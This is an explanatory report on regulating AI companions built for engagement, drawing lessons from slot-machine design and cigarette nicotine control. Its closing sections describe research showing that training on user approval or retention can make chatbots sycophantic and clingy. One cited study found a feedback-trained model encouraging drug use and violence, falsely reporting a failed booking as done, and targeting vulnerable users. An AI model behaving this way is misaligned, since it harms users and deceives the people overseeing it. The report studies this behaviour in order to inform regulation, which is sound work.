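# Regulating AI Companions Designed for Engagement: Lessons from Gambling and Tobacco

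## AI companions, and the gambling and tobacco comparison

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for an ongoing personal relationship, whether friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build products only for this purpose, and Replika is a well-known example. It began as an attempt to bring back a dead friend as a chatbot and had millions of users by 2024, according to Pataranutaporn and Mahari's essay from that year, *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*. A Replika user gives a character a name and a look and chats with it, and the character draws on their earlier conversations.

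The term "AI companion" also covers general chatbots when people use them for companionship. OpenAI's ChatGPT can write code and plan holidays, but someone who tells it about a failing marriage every night is using it as a companion.

Critics call AI companions addictive, which suggests a comparison with gambling and tobacco. Slot machines and cigarettes are legal products that their makers adjusted to keep customers coming back, and part of the income comes from people who would like to stop. Governments have regulated both for decades, so there is a record of what worked, but it is harder to tell how much of that record applies to a product that talks.

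### How many people use them

Estimates of AI companion use range from 4% to 72%, and much of the spread comes from how the question is worded. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and asked separately about companionship and emotional support. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) used a much broader measure in May, counting anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, from romantic chat to amusement.

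McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). Common Sense Media, a children's media nonprofit, surveyed 1,204 children as young as nine in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, as Gault reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

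| Survey | Group | Use counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users | Any of seven personal uses, including amusement | 27% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
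| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers, 13 to 17 | Casual conversation | 16% |
| Common Sense Media | US AI users, 9 to 17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| Gallup, in Gault | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | AI as a companion | 33% |

The Elon University and Pew figures for adults are close if only people who turn to AI when lonely are counted. Two-thirds of the companion users in the Elon survey had used AI to entertain themselves, and only a fifth had done so when lonely. A fifth of 27% is about 5% of adult internet users, near Pew's 4%. So something like one American adult in twenty uses a chatbot for company in the ordinary sense, and perhaps twice as many use one for emotional support. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

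The 72% figure is older and concerns US teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported it as the share who had used an AI companion at least once. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) noted that the definition included tools like ChatGPT as well as Replika and Character.AI, an app where users talk with invented characters. For most purposes, a better figure is the 33% of teenagers who had used bots for emotional support, friendship or intimate relationships, which the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein cites from the same survey in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026).

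Surveys may also undercount romantic and sexual use. Pataranutaporn and Mahari analysed a million ChatGPT interaction logs and found that sexual role-play was the second most popular use, whereas only 9% of companion users in the Elon University survey reported romantic chat. People may be reluctant to tell pollsters about such use. Logs also count conversations rather than people, so a few very heavy users can add as much to the total as many light users.

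Similarly, a product can have few users who each use it heavily. Pew Research Center found that only 3% of US adults use Character.AI, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. But Demanuele and Arai's *AI companions* cites early reports that active Character.AI users average two hours a day. A rule that covered only dedicated companion apps might reach some of the most intense use, but it would miss most of the users.

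### How the companies earn money

Dedicated companion apps typically offer a free version and sell a monthly subscription. Many also sell extras inside the app, such as outfits for a character or a larger message allowance. Young companies can operate for years on investors' money, and investors pay close attention to how many people use the product and how fast that number grows. Advertising is a newer source of income, and Bernstein argues that companion companies are increasingly turning to it, as social media companies did before them.

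These sources of income give companies somewhat different incentives. Advertising rewards keeping people on the product longer, since more minutes mean more chances to show an advertisement. A flat subscription rewards keeping people from cancelling. It doesn't reward extra use, because the company pays for the computing power behind every message while the fee stays the same. In an invented example, if a subscriber pays $10 a month and one subscriber in five cancels each month, the average subscriber stays 1/0.2 = 5 months and brings in $50. Halving the cancellation rate raises the average to ten months and $100, and this revenue is the same whether people stayed because the product got better or because leaving it got more painful.

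Bernstein also expects that no company will be the first to make its companion less absorbing, because it would lose users to competitors that didn't. The argument is plausible, but incentives don't show what any given company did.

### How a chatbot is made

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they give a neural network an enormous body of text and have it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), adjusting the network's internal numbers after each batch of predictions. The resulting network can continue almost any text, but it is not yet good at conversation. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer.

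Developers then train the model on example conversations, and after that on human preferences. People read two replies to the same message and pick the one they like better. From many thousands of such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any candidate reply a score. A standard formula links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. People should choose reply A half the time if the scores are equal, and about 73% of the time if A scores one point higher. The chatbot then produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

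This process can teach a model to flatter users even if no one instructs it to. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, those replies earn high scores, and Demanuele and Arai note that human feedback does tend to reward agreement over accuracy. The result is called sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

After release, the company can run live experiments in which it randomly assigns some users to version A and others to version B, compares the results on a chosen metric, and keeps the version that does better. One experiment may change very little, such as whether a reply ends with a question, but a long series can change a product considerably in ways that improve that metric. A company can also train the reward model directly on the metric, as at least one companion developer has done with retention.

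### What the companies measure

Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in messages, minutes, sessions or days. Retention is the share of users who still use a product after a set time. If 1,000 people install an app and 150 still use it thirty days later, its 30-day retention is 15%. An approval signal is a sign that a user liked a reply, such as a thumbs-up, a high rating or a choice of that reply over another.

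Engagement, retention and approval can all rise while the user gains nothing. Someone who gets a useful answer in two messages counts as less engaged than someone who spends three hours repeating the same thoughts about an ex. A widower who stops using his companion after a month because he has joined a walking club lowers retention. Approval comes closer to measuring benefit because it is the user's own judgement, but users give it within seconds, before they have tried the advice.

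Some survey evidence points to a gap between using AI and enjoying it. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 77% of US teenagers had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot", the widest gap for any screen medium in the survey. Teenagers may treat AI as a tool, like a word processor, or feel ambivalent about using it, but in either case their use of it is a poor measure of their enjoyment.

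Adults also report mixed experiences. In the Elon University survey, 77% of companion users often or sometimes felt better after talking with AI, but 35% thought the bot sometimes agreed with them too much, and 27% felt that it wanted to keep them talking.

### Heavy use, compulsive use, dependence and addiction

A person can use an AI system heavily without losing control over that use. Newsday describes a man who gave an AI system a statement of his values and his personality-test results, and used it as a "personal coach" for big decisions. He wonders whether he relies on it too much and has had to remind himself to talk to other people, which deserves his attention but is not a loss of control.

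Compulsive use continues even though the person wants to stop or cut down, or even though it harms them. For example, a student might delete a companion app before every exam and reinstall it the same night. She may well spend fewer hours on it than the man with the coach.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a companion for emotional needs, to the point where its absence causes distress or it displaces other relationships. Bernstein cites adults in intimate relationships with AI companions who were greatly distressed when a company released a new version with an altered personality. Many of them may not have wanted to stop, so a test for compulsive use would miss them. Some cases are hard to classify. One respondent in the Elon University survey lives in isolation because of ill health and relies on AI for company, and it isn't obvious that this displaces any other relationship.

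DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, includes gambling disorder. A diagnosis requires at least four of nine signs within twelve months, together with significant distress or impairment. A gambler who chases his losses, lies about them, has repeatedly failed to stop and needs his brother's money to pay the rent would qualify. The manual has no such entry for chatbots, so for now "addicted to an AI companion" is a description of someone's behavior rather than a clinical diagnosis.

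Survey measures of AI dependency can mix reliance on a tool with attachment to a companion. Common Sense Media lists among its "signs of AI dependency" that 20% of young AI users, and 42% of daily ones, would find a month without AI hard. But the question covered every kind of AI, so some of them may dread losing homework help without being attached to the AI that provides it. Of the children who use AI for homework every day, 28% find it hard to start or finish homework without it.

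### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison with gambling and tobacco seems to have no single founding text. Pataranutaporn and Mahari gave the underlying worry an early name, "addictive intelligence". They argued that public debate focused on AI systems escaping human control and neglected seduction, the pull of a partner that is endlessly charming and submissive. They doubted that people can meaningfully consent to such a relationship when, for many, the alternative is nothing at all. They proposed only research that combines technology, psychology and law, and perhaps new approaches to regulation. Demanuele and Arai used social media as their main parallel and mentioned online gambling only as another example of digital addiction.

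A much more worked-out plan came from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) set out the argument in brief, and Bernstein developed it in May 2026. She distinguishes three layers of harm:

- missing guardrails, as when a bot encourages self-harm or has sexual conversations with minors;
- design for engagement, through human-like presentation and flattery;
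- damage to social skills, above all in children.

Under her framework, a company would have to show before launch that its companion stays within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. For products already on sale, she wants mandatory reporting of harms and an agency that can order recalls. A company could often carry out a recall through a remote software update, as carmakers now do. US regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use, but she wants them to consider its effect on health instead. In her view, bills that would ban companions for minors already amount to recalls, since a company could redesign the product and bring it back.

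Bernstein's models for regulation are drugs, medical devices and cars. Gambling comes up because the United States used payment processors to limit access to online gambling sites, and tobacco because, by one estimate, a lack of social connection is about as harmful as smoking fifteen cigarettes a day. That estimate counts against AI companions only if they make people lonelier, and Bernstein cites early research that heavy, long-term use does. The Gallup survey also found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, but Gault reports that its researchers could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

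Drug approval is an awkward fit in other ways. According to Brookings, a drug takes about nine years to reach the market, while a company may change its chatbot several times in one year. It is also unclear what trial, short of following users for a long time, could show that a companion does not displace friendships. Gambling and tobacco regulation may be a better model here. Companies did not have to prove that cigarettes and slot machines were harmless to keep selling them, and regulators instead addressed design, price, advertising and the age of customers. But the comparison is imperfect because companions, unlike cigarettes and slot machines, can give advice and may help some suicidal users. Bernstein herself cites a study in which 3% of participants reported that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

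### The regulator's tasks

A regulator who wants to use these precedents has to begin with how the makers tuned the product. Research and litigation have revealed much of this for gambling machines and cigarettes, but for conversational AI most of it is still known only inside the companies. The regulator then has to weigh the harm and ask whether it is enough like the harm from gambling or smoking for the comparison to hold. The next questions are which products to cover and what the law allows, which California and New York have already faced in their companion laws. It makes sense to choose among measures only after these steps. The options are limits on design, disclosures and warnings, age rules, taxes and restrictions on advertising and pricing, and liability in court. The regulator then has to test actual products against the rules and find out after a year or two whether users are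 better off.

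## Finding out how gambling machines and cigarettes were tuned

To show that a company tuned a product for compulsive use, an investigator has to establish that a feature leads people to use the product longer, or spend more on it, than they want to, and that people at the company knew this or were aiming for it. By 2006 a US court had strong evidence of both for cigarettes. Researchers who study gambling machines know in detail how the machines work and something about how players react, but they know less about what the makers intended because they have had less access to company files.

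### How a gambling machine works

The first gambling machines, in the late 19th century, had three mechanical reels and a single payline, the line on which matching symbols win. Electronic machines later made play faster and more immersive and gave players many more ways to bet (Newall, Rockloff and colleagues, *Skill-Based Electronic Gaming Machines*, 2024). These machines now earn most of the money in many casinos. In Atlantic City in 2015, about 16,400 of them brought in $1.73 billion, or 71% of casino revenue (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses in Electronic Gaming Machines*, 2017). That is about $290 per machine per day.

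Every spin of a slot machine is a random draw from a table of possible payouts, and nothing the player does changes the odds. Rewards therefore come after an unpredictable number of tries, which psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. Animals and people on such a schedule tend to respond fast and keep going long after the rewards stop. If a machine has a one in ten chance of paying out on each spin, the chance is still one in ten after nine losses, so the player never reaches a point where it is clearly time to leave.

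Faster play costs the gambler more per hour. A player who bets $1 a spin on a machine that keeps 10% of all stakes loses ten cents a spin on average. That comes to $60 an hour at one spin every six seconds, and $120 at one every three. Replacing levers with buttons and heavy reels with screens made each spin shorter. Note acceptors then cut the time between bets. Instead of feeding in coins one by one, a player could insert a $20 bill and play from credits, without handling the money again or noticing how much was left.

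In a near miss, the reels stop just short of a jackpot, for instance with two jackpot symbols on the payline and the third directly above or below it. Near misses happen by chance on any machine, but a maker can design a machine to produce more of them. On a plain mechanical machine with three reels, each with 22 positions and one jackpot symbol, the jackpot comes up on average once in 22³ = 10,648 spins. The near miss described here comes up six times as often, because the third symbol can be above or below the line on any of the three reels.

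In an electronic machine, a chip draws a number for each reel and stops the reel at the matching position. The maker decides how many numbers lead to each position. Suppose each reel has 64 numbers, with one leading to the jackpot symbol and five leading to each of the two spaces next to it. The jackpot now comes up once in 64³ = 262,144 spins, and the near miss comes up thirty times as often. The player still sees what looks like an ordinary reel with 22 positions.

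These numbers are invented, but the industry does use this technique, which it calls a virtual reel. Inge Telnaes, who patented a version in 1984, wrote in the patent that a machine should seem to offer better chances of a payoff than it does. Two Canadian researchers, Harrigan and Dixon, later used a freedom-of-information request in Ontario to obtain manufacturers' design documents, called PAR sheets, which list the symbols on each reel and the odds of every outcome. Barton and colleagues report that the pair found near misses at rates much higher than chance would produce. Decades earlier, the psychologist B. F. Skinner had argued that almost hitting the jackpot, which "costs the owner of the device nothing", makes a person more likely to keep playing.

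### Losses disguised as wins

Electronic machines also let a player bet on many lines at once, including diagonals and zigzags. A player who bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines has bet $1. If one line pays 40 cents, the machine flashes, plays its winning music and adds 40 cents to the credit counter. The player has lost 60 cents, an outcome researchers call a "loss disguised as a win."

Betting on more lines makes these spins more common. Suppose each line pays something on 5% of spins. If the lines were independent, a player betting on 20 of them would see at least one payout on 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of spins. (Lines on a real machine share symbols, so the true figure would differ.) As Newall and colleagues note, the number of lines changes how much results vary from spin to spin, but not the average loss per dollar. With more lines, a game that would have felt like mostly losing plays music on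 most spins, at no cost to the operator.

### What experiments on players found

Barton and colleagues searched the literature in 2015 and found 51 studies that tested how players respond to near misses or disguised losses. Forty-one looked at near misses and eleven at disguised losses, with one study covering both. The studies' methods varied too much for the team to pool the results into a single estimate.

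The evidence on disguised losses is clearer. In five studies players overestimated how often they had won, and in two of these the overestimate depended on how many disguised losses they had seen. Sound seems to be a large part of the reason. Newall and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving disguised losses a different sound helped players understand that they had lost money overall. This is good evidence of effect because the experimenters changed one feature and observed the result.

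In work by Dixon and colleagues, 94% of players preferred machines with many lines to machines with one. But the two kinds differ in several ways, so this preference doesn't show that disguised losses are the attraction. The evidence is also narrow. Nine of the eleven studies come from Canada, several of them from one group of researchers, and Harrigan, who worked with Dixon on the design documents, co-wrote the review. Repeating the main results elsewhere would be useful.

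Near misses have attracted much more research, with less consistent results. Nine studies found that they affect the motivation to play or persist. Most of the studies that measured feelings found that players dislike near misses, so a near miss can be unpleasant and still make someone want another spin. Players usually sweat more, a standard sign of arousal, after a near miss. Barton and colleagues report this effect in 10 of 11 studies, but their detailed results describe only ten, including one in which only wins had the effect. Heart rate rose in two studies, fell in two and didn't change in two. One experiment found that patients with damage to the insula, a brain region that helps process bodily feelings, didn't show the usual rise in motivation after a near miss.

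The results on actual gambling are the weakest:

- Three studies found longer sessions with near misses, but three others found no effect on the number of bets.
- After a near miss, players bet more in one study, less in another and the same in a third.
- In two studies players could not tell apart machines that had different rates of near misses.

The evidence that near misses make people gamble more is thin, but Barton and colleagues still think that Queensland's ban on deliberately designed near misses looks justified. They may be right, though a regulator would do better to defend such a ban on the ground that virtual reels mislead people about their odds, which it can prove from the machine's mathematics.

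None of these experiments measured whether a feature causes gambling disorder, and most of the near-miss studies used simulated machines. Observational studies come closer to measuring harm. People who gamble on machines seek treatment sooner after they start than other gamblers do, according to work by Breen and Zimmerman that the review cites. But machines also seem to attract more people with depression than other forms of gambling do, which may explain some of the difference.

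### Schüll's fieldwork in Las Vegas

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll went to Las Vegas to learn how someone comes to spend a whole night at a gambling machine and why its designers built it as they did, which a laboratory experiment can't show. For her book *Addiction by Design* (2012), she spent years interviewing gamblers, many of whom were in self-help groups or treatment. She also interviewed machine and casino designers and went to the industry's trade shows.

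Gamblers told her about "the zone", a trance-like state in which time, money and other people fade away. Many no longer played to win but to keep playing, and some found a big win irritating because it broke the rhythm. If they are right about themselves, speed, smooth controls and small payouts that make the credits last matter more than the jackpot. Disguised losses would then keep people playing partly by slowing the fall in their credits, in addition to any false belief about winning. Newall and colleagues also mention dissociative states in machine gambling, and suggest that newer machines with games of skill could be less harmful if the games interrupt such states.

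Schüll reports that designers talked about "time on device", which is close to what chatbot companies call engagement. They said features such as note acceptors and comfortable seating were meant to prevent interruptions to play. They spoke far more about revenue and giving customers what they want than about addiction. This is good evidence that the industry meant to lengthen play, but much weaker evidence that anyone set out to create addicts. Still, designers who tried to keep people at a machine for as long as possible could have expected that some would be unable to stop.

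Schüll sought out gamblers in trouble for her interviews, so her book can't show how common the zone is among ordinary customers. Some of those gamblers may also have been looking for an escape and would have found it elsewhere.

The industry usually answers, as Schüll discusses, that most customers play without problems and that addiction lies in the person rather than the machine. Most customers do play without problems, which counts against very broad restrictions. But this doesn't show that addiction lies in the person, since a feature that is harmless to most people can still do a lot of damage to a vulnerable minority. Makers also stress that every spin is random. A machine with a virtual reel can meet that standard and still mislead players through the way its reels display the draw.

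### How cigarette makers controlled nicotine

A cigarette maker can control how much nicotine is in the tobacco, how much of it gets into the smoke, and how easily the smoker absorbs it. The amount in the tobacco depends largely on the choice of leaf. Nicotine levels vary between strains of tobacco, between types such as burley and oriental, and between the upper and lower leaves of the same plant, so a manufacturer can reach a target level by blending different leaves.

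The National Cancer Institute (2001) compared the rest of the process to a complicated recipe, in which changing one ingredient affects the others. For example, tiny holes in the filter let in air and dilute the smoke. Each puff then burns less tobacco, so the cigarette lasts for more puffs, which would cancel some of the reduction. Makers can correct for this by using less tobacco or by treating the paper so the cigarette burns faster between puffs. The institute cited a 1980 Philip Morris document on this point but cautioned against treating such design features as trade secrets. Outside experts knew many of the techniques, but much less about what the companies had learned from using them.

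Smoke chemistry affects absorption. Nicotine molecules come in two forms, one with an electric charge and one without, and the uncharged or "free" form evaporates and passes through membranes more easily. The split depends on acidity:

share of free nicotine ≈ 1 / (1 + 10^(8 − pH))

About 1% of the nicotine is free at a pH of 6, and about 9% at a pH of 7, which is less acidic. A cigarette maker who adds an alkaline substance such as ammonia can therefore increase free nicotine many times over without adding any nicotine. But these figures come from a formula for nicotine in water, and smoke is a more complicated mixture, so they can't be used to work out how much faster the drug reaches a smoker's brain.

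Other additives make smoke easier to inhale. Menthol cools the throat and hides the harshness of tobacco, according to *Addiction Manipulation*, a page from Tobacco Tactics, a University of Bath project that monitors the industry. Sugars produce acetaldehyde when they burn, which makes the smoke milder and strengthens the effects of nicotine. A company could add either for taste and still make the cigarette more addictive.

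### "Light" cigarettes and the smoking machine

For decades, US tar and nicotine figures came from a machine. It took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute, and a filter pad collected what came through. Companies sold cigarettes with low readings as "light" or "low tar", labels that governments later restricted.

Smokers who want more nicotine change how they smoke, which the machine doesn't do. Researchers call this compensation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that holes in the filter let in enough air to make up half of every puff. The machine then draws 17.5 ml of smoke per puff instead of 35. A smoker who wants more nicotine takes a 50 ml puff, and his lips cover enough of the holes to cut the air to a quarter. He gets 37.5 ml of smoke, more than the machine would draw from a cigarette with no holes. Smokers may also puff more often, inhale more deeply, hold the smoke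 in longer or smoke more cigarettes.

Many smokers block the ventilation holes in cigarette filters without knowing it. Davis, Lombardo and Prue, at the University of Mississippi, watched people smoke ventilated cigarettes for a 1983 paper later found in Philip Morris's files. Earlier interviews had put the share of smokers who block the holes at between 32% and 69%. The smokers in the study denied doing so, but the researchers saw them block the holes during the last few puffs, when the cigarette was hard to hold any other way. Those puffs also have the most concentrated toxic smoke. Extracts from the paper appear in *Internal tobacco industry documents related to ventilated filters*, compiled by the Swiss anti-smoking group OxyRomandie.

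The companies defended the labels as accurate. In a petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that words like "light" correctly summarised the official machine readings. The words did match the readings, but the readings were a poor guide to what would reach a smoker's lungs, which is what people who switched to light brands for their health wanted to know.

### The findings in *United States v. Philip Morris*

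In 1999 the US government sued the major cigarette companies for fraud under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law Congress aimed at organised crime. The trial began in 2004 and lasted nine months, without a jury. Judge Gladys Kessler admitted nearly 14,000 exhibits, heard 84 witnesses in person and took written testimony from another 162, according to the Department of Justice's brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. Because this was a civil case, the government had to show only that its claims were more likely true than not. Kessler's opinion of August 2006 contains more than 4,000 findings of fact.

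The judge quoted her main findings again in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of 2012, when she settled the wording of public corrections that the companies had to publish. On design, she had found that the companies controlled nicotine precisely, so as to "provide doses of nicotine sufficient to create and sustain addiction". She listed the means:

- leaf blending and reconstituted tobacco, a sheet that makers produce from stems and scraps;
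- filter design, the choice of paper and ventilation holes;
- additives, including ammonia to control the pH of the smoke;
- substances that make the cigarette burn faster.

All the while, the companies repeatedly denied in public that they manipulated nicotine.

She found that the companies knew enough about compensation to see that light cigarettes offered no clear health benefit. They hid this knowledge and marketed the brands to reassure and retain smokers who might otherwise have quit.

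The court gave two different accounts of how ammonia in cigarettes leads people to smoke more. In 2006 it found that ammonia controls pH and so the delivery of nicotine, but the correction that the judge approved in 2012 mentions only that ammonia makes a cigarette taste less harsh. Both can be true, but a regulator who wanted to restrict ammonia would need to know which effect matters.

Internal documents were central to the government's case. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that nicotine is addictive and that his company was in the business of selling it. William Dunn, a psychologist at Philip Morris, advised colleagues in 1972 to think of a cigarette pack as a container for a day's supply of nicotine, and a cigarette as a dispenser for a single dose. The companies long insisted in public that the link between smoking and disease was an open question.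 In a document in the government's brief, a senior Philip Morris executive explained that the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

Regulators had been through many of the papers before the trial. David Kessler, who ran the Food and Drug Administration for most of the 1990s and is not related to the judge, testified in his *Written Direct Testimony* (2004) that the agency had reviewed evidence on all of the defendants and concluded that cigarettes are devices for delivering nicotine. Its discoveries included Y-1, a tobacco plant that Brown & Williamson had bred to contain about twice the usual amount of nicotine. It is hard to think of an innocent reason to develop such a plant in secret, though the company said it wanted to maintain the taste of low-tar cigarettes.

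### How the companies answered

Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, said the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence presented at trial", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The judge had found no proof for the government's claim that the companies chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes.

On appeal, however, the companies relied on legal arguments. According to the Department of Justice, their lawyer told the appeals court that they disagreed with the factual findings but had not challenged any of them. The appeal decision therefore adds less to the factual case than it might seem to. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009), the D.C. Circuit judges wrote that they might not have reached all the same conclusions, but that the findings had enough evidence to stand.

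R.J. Reynolds objected that the trial court had not found a single individual who said something he believed to be false. This objection matters to anyone trying to prove what a company intended, because in a large company a press officer can deny, without lying, a fact known to a scientist he has never met. Like the companies, the appeals judges doubted that a court can establish intent to defraud by combining what different employees know. They upheld the ruling because the evidence allowed the narrower inference that chief executives and heads of research knew what their own companies' studies had found, and made or approved public statements that contradicted it.

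### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | On effect | On intent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Results of the company's own tests, which may be better or worse than outside research | What particular people knew and wanted |
| Laboratory tests | Whether a feature changes behaviour or bodily responses, usually over a short period | Almost nothing |
| Machine mathematics | Exact odds and the rate of near misses, but not how players respond | That someone chose those odds, but not why |
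| Interviews | What use feels like, but not how common the experience is | What designers are willing to say about their aims |

The mathematics of a gambling machine is the hardest of these to dispute, because nobody weights a virtual reel by accident and anyone with the design documents can recalculate the odds. But the motive behind a feature can differ from what it appears to be. British fruit machines have "nudge" and "hold" buttons that seem to give players some control over the result. According to Newall and colleagues, makers added this token element of skill because the government would not license machines of pure chance for pubs, though a critic might take the buttons for a trick to encourage false hope. Even with the buttons, players have no chance of coming out ahead in the long run.

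Interviews are most useful for suggesting what to test. The gamblers Schüll interviewed drew attention to speed and continuity, which experiments on near misses can easily overlook. People are less reliable about the details of their own behaviour, as with the smokers who denied covering the filter holes when they had.

Company documents are the best evidence of intent, but they need careful reading. A university paper in a company's files proves only that the company had it. Showing that anyone acted on it takes a memo or a design change. Lawyers also choose the most damaging exhibits from millions of pages, though some of the worst material may never reach a court. In 2004 the trial judge found that eleven senior people at Philip Morris had broken her order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the Department of Justice's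 *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

The case on light cigarettes is so strong because different kinds of evidence agree. The mechanics of the filter explain how smokers compensate, researchers watched them doing it, and the companies' own files show that the companies knew. The evidence on gambling machines is less complete. The design documents and the patent clearly show what makers did to create near misses, but the effect on how much people gamble is uncertain. Good experiments show how players misread disguised losses, but there is little public evidence of what the designers intended.

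Outsiders could buy a cigarette and take it apart, and with some persistence get the odds of a slot machine. Evidence of what the makers knew took much longer to come out. Yeaman's 1963 memo reached the public only in 1994, after someone leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson's files.

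## Finding out what a conversational AI was trained to do

A chatbot is harder to examine than a cigarette. The model runs on the company's computers, and the company can replace it overnight. Even an engineer with a full copy would see only billions of numbers, none labeled with a purpose such as "keep the user talking". An investigator can learn more from what the company rewarded in training, which versions it tested on users, and why it kept the ones it did.

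A companion can become clingy in at least three ways. The developer can directly reward long conversations or repeat visits during training. It can reward replies that users approve of, which can also teach the companion to flatter them. Or it can test many versions of the product and keep the one that retains users best, even if engagement played no part in training. A documented reward for retention is much stronger evidence of intent than a habit that developed from thumbs-up ratings, which the company's engineers may not have expected.

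### Rewarding conversation length and retention

Suppose a user says goodnight and the chatbot has two candidate replies. Reply A wishes her a good sleep. Reply B mentions something she said earlier and asks if she has another minute. A reward model gives A 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for predicted continuation, the estimated chance that she will write again. B gets 0.6 for quality and 0.7 for continuation. The company combines the two:

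score = quality + w × continuation

Here w is the weight on continuation. A scores 0.8 + 0.2w and B scores 0.6 + 0.7w, so B wins once w exceeds 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, A wins by 0.86 to 0.81 and the chatbot says goodnight. At 0.5, B wins by 0.95 to 0.90 and the chatbot tries to keep her talking. Nobody asked for this behavior, and the engineer who raised the weight may have been worried about dull replies in the middle of a conversation, but the same weight also affects how the chatbot replies at bedtime.

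The numbers are invented, but at least one company has published a reward of this kind. Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with fictional characters, and by 2023 it had millions of daily users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to build chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention". They further trained an open model with six billion parameters on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

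Paying people to compare replies is slow and expensive, so the team used the behavior of Chai's users instead. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing after it, did not press the button that asks for a different reply, or both. The team trained a reward model on millions of past conversations to predict this. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

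The team tested three such reward models on separate groups of new users for thirty days, against a group whose chatbot had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 15% of users would have stayed for thirty days anyway, a 30.3% increase brings the share to about 19.5%.

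In the table, the reward that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at raising retention, so a regulator who looked only at session length could miss a company that was optimizing heavily for return visits. High retention alone is also poor evidence of manipulation. Avoiding replies that users reject sounds like ordinary quality control, and it raised retention twice as much as rewarding continuation did.

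Irvine and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among replies, and planned to retrain the chatbot itself later. But selection alone can change behaviour a good deal. Suppose one in ten of a chatbot's draft replies to a goodbye is clingy, and the reward model always scores a clingy one highest. The user would then get a clingy reply 34% of the time with four drafts (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% of the time with sixteen. The team tried sixteen drafts, and conversations grew longer still, but it stayed with four because sixteen needed more computing and delayed the replies. An extra second before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

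Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which suggests that the apps with the most users can tune their models most effectively.

The paper is unusually direct evidence because the company stated its objective, and random assignment shows that the reward models changed how much people used the app. Parts of the paper are still a rough draft, with a few results marked "X%". More importantly, the team assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves, and never asked whether they had wanted to stop. The paper describes a system from 2023, so it can't show what Chai or its competitors do today.

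### Rewarding approval

Rewarding an AI for people's approval also teaches it their preference for agreement, though this reward looks more innocent than one for engagement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found that models of human preference often favour a convincing sycophantic answer over an accurate one that contradicts the user.

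Training a model on users' ratings also risks teaching it to tailor its replies to please each user. Users rate replies about their own lives, in conversations full of clues about what they want to hear. This risk is mostly absent with paid reviewers, because the model has little information about each reviewer and can only learn what pleases them on average.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training on user feedback can lead a model to manipulate and deceive users. An experiment on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful, so they had one AI model play the users and give thumbs up or thumbs down. Over several rounds, they retrained a second model on those ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe.

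Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model began to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the simulated user wanted encouragement. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The team then had only 2% of the therapy users reward it. The model learned to recognise those users and encouraged their bad ideas, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. The profiles of the 2% described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that description.

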